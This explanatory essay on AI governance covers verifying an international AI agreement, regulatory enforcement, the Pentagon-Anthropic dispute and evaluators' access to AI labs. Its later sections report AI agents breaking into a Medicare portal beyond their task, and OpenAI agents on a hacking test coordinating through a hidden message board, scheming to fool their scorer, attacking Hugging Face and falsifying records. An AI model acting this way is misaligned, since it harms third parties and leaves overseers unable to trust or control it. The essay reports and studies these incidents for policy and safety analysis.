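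Scher and colleagues would ban the most dangerous research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to interview. Without such a ban, they warn, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall by a factor of three each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three.

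A cheater under Plan A also has to overtake public projects that are still advancing. If the country's total computing power doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to less than 0.05% in five years. Under a halt, the hidden project's rivals would not be advancing, so Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total. Their agreement is also meant to last longer, so it depends more on suppressing research and continuing to look for hidden chips.

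The project would have to stay secret all this time. Plan A describes a hypothetical project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, which the Chinese government hides beneath a hydroelectric power station. That many H100s would need roughly 700 megawatts with cooling, as much as a large power station produces, though newer chips would need less for the same computing power. If other countries had a 10% chance of discovering the project each year, they would have a 34% chance of finding it within four years and a 65% chance within ten. A longer agreement therefore gives the cheater more time to finish but also makes discovery more likely.

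Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could do it in a few months if there were no agreement. Anyone who thinks cheating is easy should therefore worry even more about an open race. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it doesn't make Plan A safe. In the world he describes, the agreement would still fail after two years unless somebody found the hidden project first.

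### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

R Street objected that a compliant AI programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. That is largely true from outside a data centre, but inspectors inside can measure differences between training a model and running one.

Racks of chips that train a model together normally exchange large updates. An update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is about a terabyte. Racks that answer customers' questions mostly need to send text. If inspectors limited each rack's connection to 10 megabytes a second, the text could still get through, but a single update would take more than a day.

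Some newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often, so inspectors would need a second check. They could record the traffic and rerun a random sample of the declared computations on separate machines. If they reran one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1,000 computations, and a more than 99% chance of catching one who falsified 5,000.

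None of this is ready for a treaty. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is a working paper that proposes equipment engineers could add to existing data centres and asks other researchers where they disagree. Counting operations would not be enough to verify compliance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training computation, or the share of computing spent on training, is little evidence of whether a developer is complying. A developer could stay below a numerical limit while using a forbidden method.

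Rules on weapons are harder still to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check some AI agreements, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An inspector might confirm that a data centre is not training a large model, but no navy will let a rival examine the software in its drones. Bessent's rule about human involvement in "major military actions" is therefore much less suitable for this kind of agreement than a limit on large training runs.

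### What the leader gives up

An agreement can be verifiable and still favour one side. Scher and colleagues admit that theirs would give up the American lead in AI, and Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up. If the deal then failed, destroying the new chips would not restore that lead, because Chinese developers would keep what they had learned from American research.

The United States could quickly lose its lead if it slowed down alone. If China were eight months behind and kept its present pace while American progress fell to half speed, China would close the gap in 16 months. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American pause.

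Kokotajlo disagrees, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American ideas and on distillation. He now thinks he should have recommended that the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One rule he suggests would require developers to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50% and slow China's as well.

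He is probably right that copying explains part of China's speed. But copying helps a follower catch up with the leader more than it helps the follower overtake, and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would advance once they had caught up. An American government could limit the risk by making the rule temporary and watching whether the gap closed.

China might also turn down a joint agreement. Alexander expects Beijing to accept one because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing, because it leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation. An eight-month gap in AI may not convince it to accept such intrusive inspections. The Plan A team conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

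A government that cares only about winning will want an agreement mainly when it is behind, which is when its rival will want one least. Both governments are likely to want an agreement only if each also fears losing control of its own AI, or if neither knows who is ahead.

In the version of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, when the two governments coordinated constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each country calling one another all the time. An agreement between governments that distrust each other would thus require far more contact after it was signed than they have now.

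### How intrusive the monitoring would be

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that ordinary computers are too weak to matter, in response to the common charge that defenders of chip controls want to spy on everybody's computer. The largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised chips. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

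This answers the worry about home computers, at least until better methods make them more useful, but not the worry about data centres. The blogger argues that Plan A would make it technically easy for governments to read what people ask AI systems, in a future where almost every business and political campaign relies on them. The plan guarantees that operators will not store some customers' conversations, but it caps this service at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a millionth of the cap on computing without that guarantee.

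The Plan A team replied that its plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that without the plan a few companies or governments would have even more power over people. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor chips, but fear that an unrestrained race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Neither argument removes the danger that a government might keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. Foreign inspectors would have little reason to object, since their job would be to look for forbidden training.

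Cryptography may eventually let inspectors confirm, without seeing the model or the customer's text, that an operator ran an approved program. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. But inspectors would need proofs for only a tiny random sample of computations, so this may be less of an obstacle than it sounds.

### Safety research that rivals could share

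American and Chinese engineers could develop monitoring equipment together before their governments agree on any limits. Hawks would ask whether this helps China build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that shared safety protocols and ways of verifying agreements may be suitable areas for cooperation.

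A device that measures traffic between chips doesn't make a model more capable, and both countries need to examine its design before they can rely on it. A protocol for shutting down an escaped agent can also be useful without revealing how a developer trained the agent. Joint work on testing whether models can help design a biological weapon would be riskier, because it requires the kind of specialist knowledge that Singer would not share.

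Verification research can still leak secrets if engineers test their equipment in a working frontier data centre, where they might learn how the other side protects its models. They could instead use a small test site with publicly available models. The United States and the Soviet Union took a bolder approach in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but they had not yet ratified it, partly because Washington doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. After the joint measurements they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

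## How governments bargain with and coerce AI companies

An agreement with Beijing would do little good if Washington could not make American AI companies keep to it. Governments can inspect, fine or close companies within their borders, which gives them more power over those companies than over a rival state. But officials depend on these companies for information that nobody else has, and a company that expects punishment has a reason to withhold it.

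### Why regulators start low

Ayres and Braithwaite give the best-known answer to this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they argue that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions. They observe that the US government often regulates business ineffectively despite taking a more adversarial tone than other governments.

One model of enforcement, which *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls arguably the most influential recent one, arranges a regulator's responses in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by explaining the rule and asking the company to follow it. If that fails, it moves up to a warning, then a fine, and finally to excluding the company from the market. When the company's conduct improves, the regulator moves back down. This works like tit for tat, except that the regulator can choose how severely to retaliate.

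Persuasion works better when the regulator can also impose penalties. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that companies respond to persuasion partly because they know the regulator can escalate. An earlier Braithwaite paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, says that regulators need a range of smaller sanctions as well as a severe one. If a government's only sanction is to ban a model that hospitals and banks rely on, officials are unlikely to use it over a late report, and the company knows this.

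Starting with the harshest penalty can also give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company discovers its own AI agent has broken into somebody's computers. It loses 5 points if it reports the break-in, and 40 if it hides the break-in and somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the company would lose 8 points on average by hiding the break-in, so it reports. If the regulator imposed the full 40 in either case, the company would lose 40 points by reporting and still only 8 on average by hiding. Even with the lighter penalty for reporting, the company would keep quiet if outsiders found only 10% of hidden break-ins, because its average loss from hiding would then be 4 points.

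Braithwaite's website lists studies that support responsive regulation, but he is hardly a neutral judge of it, and regulators have often found it difficult to escalate gradually. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* argues that the harshest step in an escalation can backfire when it is violent, which matters more for threats to bomb data centres than for fines.

### What governments can compel today

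The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at the base of the pyramid because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, and Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee it. So far, it is mainly useful as a public standard that journalists and Congress can hold the signatories to.

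Illinois has gone further by writing audit duties into state law. An audit forces a company to show its records to an outsider, who may discover a broken promise that the company would not have disclosed. How much this helps depends on whether the auditor can see unreleased models that the company uses internally, and on what happens after a bad report.

Federal inquiries can also force companies to hand over information. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and sworn testimony, but it generally has to reach a settlement or win a case to change how a company behaves. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A Senate committee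 can subpoena witnesses but cannot fine a company for an unsafe model.

The European Union has the most complete range of enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. These powers are too new to have much of a record. The Commission may also find it hard to order a recall, because that would hurt European businesses that depend on the model and would probably anger Washington.

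The US government's equivalent maximum penalty, as a customer, is to refuse to buy a company's products and stop its contractors from using them. It did this to Anthropic in a dispute that had little to do with enforcing safety rules.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account, based mainly on undisputed facts.

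American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

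The department denied planning either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should decide. The department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could telephone for permission if they needed an exception. The department's concern was reasonable, since no military wants to make such a call in the middle of an operation.

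On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Defense Department's terms for using Claude. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and to cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

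Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed on 3 March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

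Talks continued despite the formal designations. A day after them, on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos. Coercion did not end contact with Anthropic, just as chip controls did not end contact with Beijing, but it also did not produce the concession Hegseth had demanded.

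### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either.

| Measure | Ruling | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Blocked |
| Ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Blocked |
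| Exclusion from military systems under Section 3252 | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Blocked |
| Exclusion from defence work under the Supply Chain Security Act | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. But Anthropic showed that it cannot alter, shut down or see a model once the military has installed it, and the department produced no contrary evidence. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that when she first blocked the measures in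 March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude".

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing one company's financial losses against judges interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Its September ruling rests on the wording of the Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while the Act covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

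The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that a supplier that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not the kind of risk this law covers (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

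The majority is right to worry that a future version of Claude could arrive with refusals the department had not expected. But the department tests each new model before using it, and it could also change supplier. Its reading of the law is so broad that it could probably exclude nearly any AI developer on the same grounds, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided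 two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the president's side.

The government skipped most of the pyramid's steps. The Notice & Comment blog points out that the government could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Hegseth also called his decision "final", which left Anthropic no way to earn a reversal.

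The government also undermined its own threat by saying in a later court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. If so, the threat gave Anthropic no reason to give in. Rehman and his co-authors raised the same objection to MAIM.

The dispute may also have made other AI developers more cautious about speaking. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. The employees had an interest in the outcome, but officials rely on people like them to learn about dangers that outsiders cannot see.

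### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

Australia had a stronger complaint against OpenAI and responded more mildly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have.

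Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public search page, without a password. It read parts of the site's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

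| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
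| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened. OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox for security tips. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and that how it had given notice was unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts".

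The anger about late notification was fair, but judging by the dates, a reporting deadline would probably have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of recording it, Australia would have learned of it roughly 26 days sooner. The longest delay came earlier, before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted a review of billions of test and training runs. A duty to monitor agents while they work would therefore have saved more time than a deadline.

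The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of OpenAI's email until nine days after it arrived. Albanese acknowledged that Australia's own systems had missed the break-in (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). A warning about an escaped agent could be delayed in the same way after reaching Beijing through the planned incident channel.

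The government had not noticed anything, so OpenAI might well have avoided consequences by staying silent, but it reported anyway. Perhaps it feared a leak by an employee more than an official complaint, or wanted to look responsible after the Hugging Face attack. Either way, Australian officials had a reason not to make the company regret reporting.

After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal, the government set up a taskforce to review its handling of AI incidents, ordered a forensic investigation and began moving the portal's statistics to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The taskforce is also considering whether anyone committed a crime, which may be hard to establish because OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. The breach has given the government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

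Australia could not easily have gone much further up the pyramid alone, because OpenAI is based in the United States and banning its products would also hurt their Australian users. Braithwaite suggests that a poor country facing a powerful corporation should escalate through networks, by enlisting others with more influence over it. Australia isn't poor, but it could similarly share its evidence with American investigators or agree on a common reporting rule with other governments.

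### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also withdraw its cooperation without breaking any law. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company said it would instead publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

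The newsletter Transformer called Anthropic's policy change "the end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any one moment that alarmed people.

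Kaplan's reason follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, and he may well be sincere. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to stop is most valuable when the company has strong reasons to continue. Anyone who relied on the promise learned that the company could cancel it by editing a document.

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions on military use, at a possible cost of billions of dollars. So companies do sometimes keep voluntary commitments under pressure. The restrictions on Claude could do some good even if OpenAI sold the military a model without them, whereas a pause would achieve much less if everyone else kept going. This is only one company in one week, but it fits the prediction from game theory that voluntary promises are least reliable when they help only if competitors make them too. The commitments in the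 White House Accord are easier to keep than a pause and so more likely to last, but they also protect less.

Punishing Anthropic for the change would have been a mistake, because it would have taught other companies never to promise anything. A law that made every frontier developer pause under the same conditions would remove the company's stated reason for the change. If Anthropic then lobbied against such a law, its critics would have much better evidence of bad faith.

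### When cooperation has failed enough

The Pentagon had a weak case for coercion because it could have got what it needed without it. Anthropic had been open about its terms, had kept to its contract and had offered to help with the move to another supplier. Its refusal to sell on different terms broke no promise and put nobody in danger. A government in that position can reasonably stop buying, but forbidding other companies to deal with the supplier is a punishment and needs a better reason.

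OpenAI gave Australia more cause, because its agent had entered a government computer without permission. Investigating and writing a clearer rule seems about right for a first breach that did little damage and that the company reported itself. A second breach after the rule was in place would justify a fine, and proof that OpenAI had hidden a breach would justify a much larger one, since governments can hardly regulate companies that conceal their accidents. By September, OpenAI had also disclosed several other cases of agents misbehaving. Unless regulators in different countries share information, each may think it is dealing with a first offence.

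The pyramid has a serious limitation when the possible harm is catastrophic. It grew out of fields like nursing-home inspection, where an official can try persuasion first and get tougher if it fails. Suppose a developer keeps releasing models without adequate safeguards, and each release carries a 1% chance of disaster. A regulator that needs four releases to reach a ban has accepted a total risk of about 4%. If the chance is 10% per release, the total is about 34%. With risks like these, a regulator should be allowed to stop a release first and discuss it afterwards. Braithwaite describes starting with persuasion as a presumption, which leaves room for this exception.

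The power to issue emergency orders would be easy to abuse, as the Pentagon's four-page case against Anthropic shows. An order could expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and the regulator could be required to publish whatever evidence it can safely reveal. The order should also state what the developer must do to have it lifted, such as pass a particular test or fix a particular weakness. The developer can then spend the time repairing its model instead of fighting for its survival.

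## Whether safety advocates should work with AI companies or oppose them

Safety advocates outside government lack regulators' powers to fine AI companies or demand their records, and they disagree about how to influence the companies. Some work with frontier developers by testing their models, advising them or taking jobs there. Others oppose the developers through public condemnation, boycotts, protests and campaigns to stop development.

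### The reasons on each side

Supporters of engagement argue that the most important evidence is inside the companies. Models can misbehave during training or internal use, and some evaluators say a check at the end of development can miss this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. In return, each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. The report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR now wants companies to log such incidents and let independent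 researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he argued that safety advocates can do some good even at a reckless company. A developer in a race may refuse any safety measure that slows it down, but about ten employees who care about safety could still get it to adopt some that require few resources.

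Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that people worried about AI had neglected the public in favour of technical research and quiet influence. PauseAI holds lawful protests and lobbies for an international pause. Another group, Stop AI, uses civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that the company stop developing frontier AI. He ended it after about a month without achieving his demand.

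Boycotts of AI companies have so far had aims other than safety. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly because OpenAI's president had made a political donation and US immigration authorities were using the company's technology.

Some opponents also refuse to work for the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on Plan A, left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer expected it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

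Much of this disagreement depends on whether advocates could persuade governments to halt AI development. If governments won't act in time, better monitoring at OpenAI reduces the danger a little, while a failed protest achieves nothing. But if they might, an evaluator could delay the halt by making politicians feel that the companies are under control.

### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

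The hardest test of working with AI companies came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and chains of thought.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each had to break into a program through a specified security flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there by creating folders whose names other agents could read. About 1,200 agents later used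 this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They held back because they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for a way past this check, but OpenAI had never set it up, so they could have cheated successfully on the first night.

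One agent handed out assignments to hundreds of others, and some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly hoping that records of earlier test runs would show how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

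According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that its agents broke in to steal the test's answers. Outside reviewers found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in to learn how to fool the scorer. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

The agents had also falsified records, which sounded like an attempt to hide the attack from OpenAI. The reviewers found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them easily noticed tests, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is only modestly reassuring, because the same technique could mislead a person who relied on the transcript.

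### What the reviewers were allowed to see

OpenAI first gave the reviewers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, from agents that had used the message board. They substantially expanded and revised their report as a result, so its quality depended on OpenAI's willingness to let them return.

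The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also ended the investigation period on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

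The reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had closed off access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The reviewers also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would get through about three million tokens, perhaps one of the 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers therefore had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

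OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers kept the right to describe these terms and to tell readers if something important was missing. They said that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing.

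### Whether access buys silence

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* praised the reviewers but argued that OpenAI got the publicity of an independent review without the scrutiny. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lends this some support. It says that METR and Redwood carried out a third-party assessment, which informed OpenAI's own analysis. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims, but a hurried reader could easily assume they had.

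There is also direct evidence that access affects what evaluators write. Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their main findings and deserve credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

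Other evaluations gave OpenAI even more control. In June, METR (2026) opened its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Later that summer, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

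Employees can face stronger pressure to keep quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand after the news site Vox exposed it in May 2024.

Defenders of the Hugging Face review reply that the public would otherwise have had only the company's account. They are right that the review added a great deal. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside review was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report 37, even though the review covered a narrower subject.

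Evaluators who work with an AI company may give it credibility it doesn't deserve, and this risk is easier to reduce than to remove. If evaluators can announce that the company has cut something important from their report, readers will suspect the worst, so the company has less to gain by cutting it. If evaluators must keep quiet about the cuts, readers have much less reason to trust a reassuring report. Evaluators who cannot obtain the right to disclose cuts should probably turn the work down, unless their private advice to the company is valuable enough by itself.

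### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

The companies were less generous in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

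Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do competent work, but a damaging report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk as well as its fee.

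By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR access, on much better terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, signed on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, with those described by Infobae and in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

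| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees selected by OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may request cuts in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may restrict supporting evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
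| Explaining the limits | METR may describe the cuts and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

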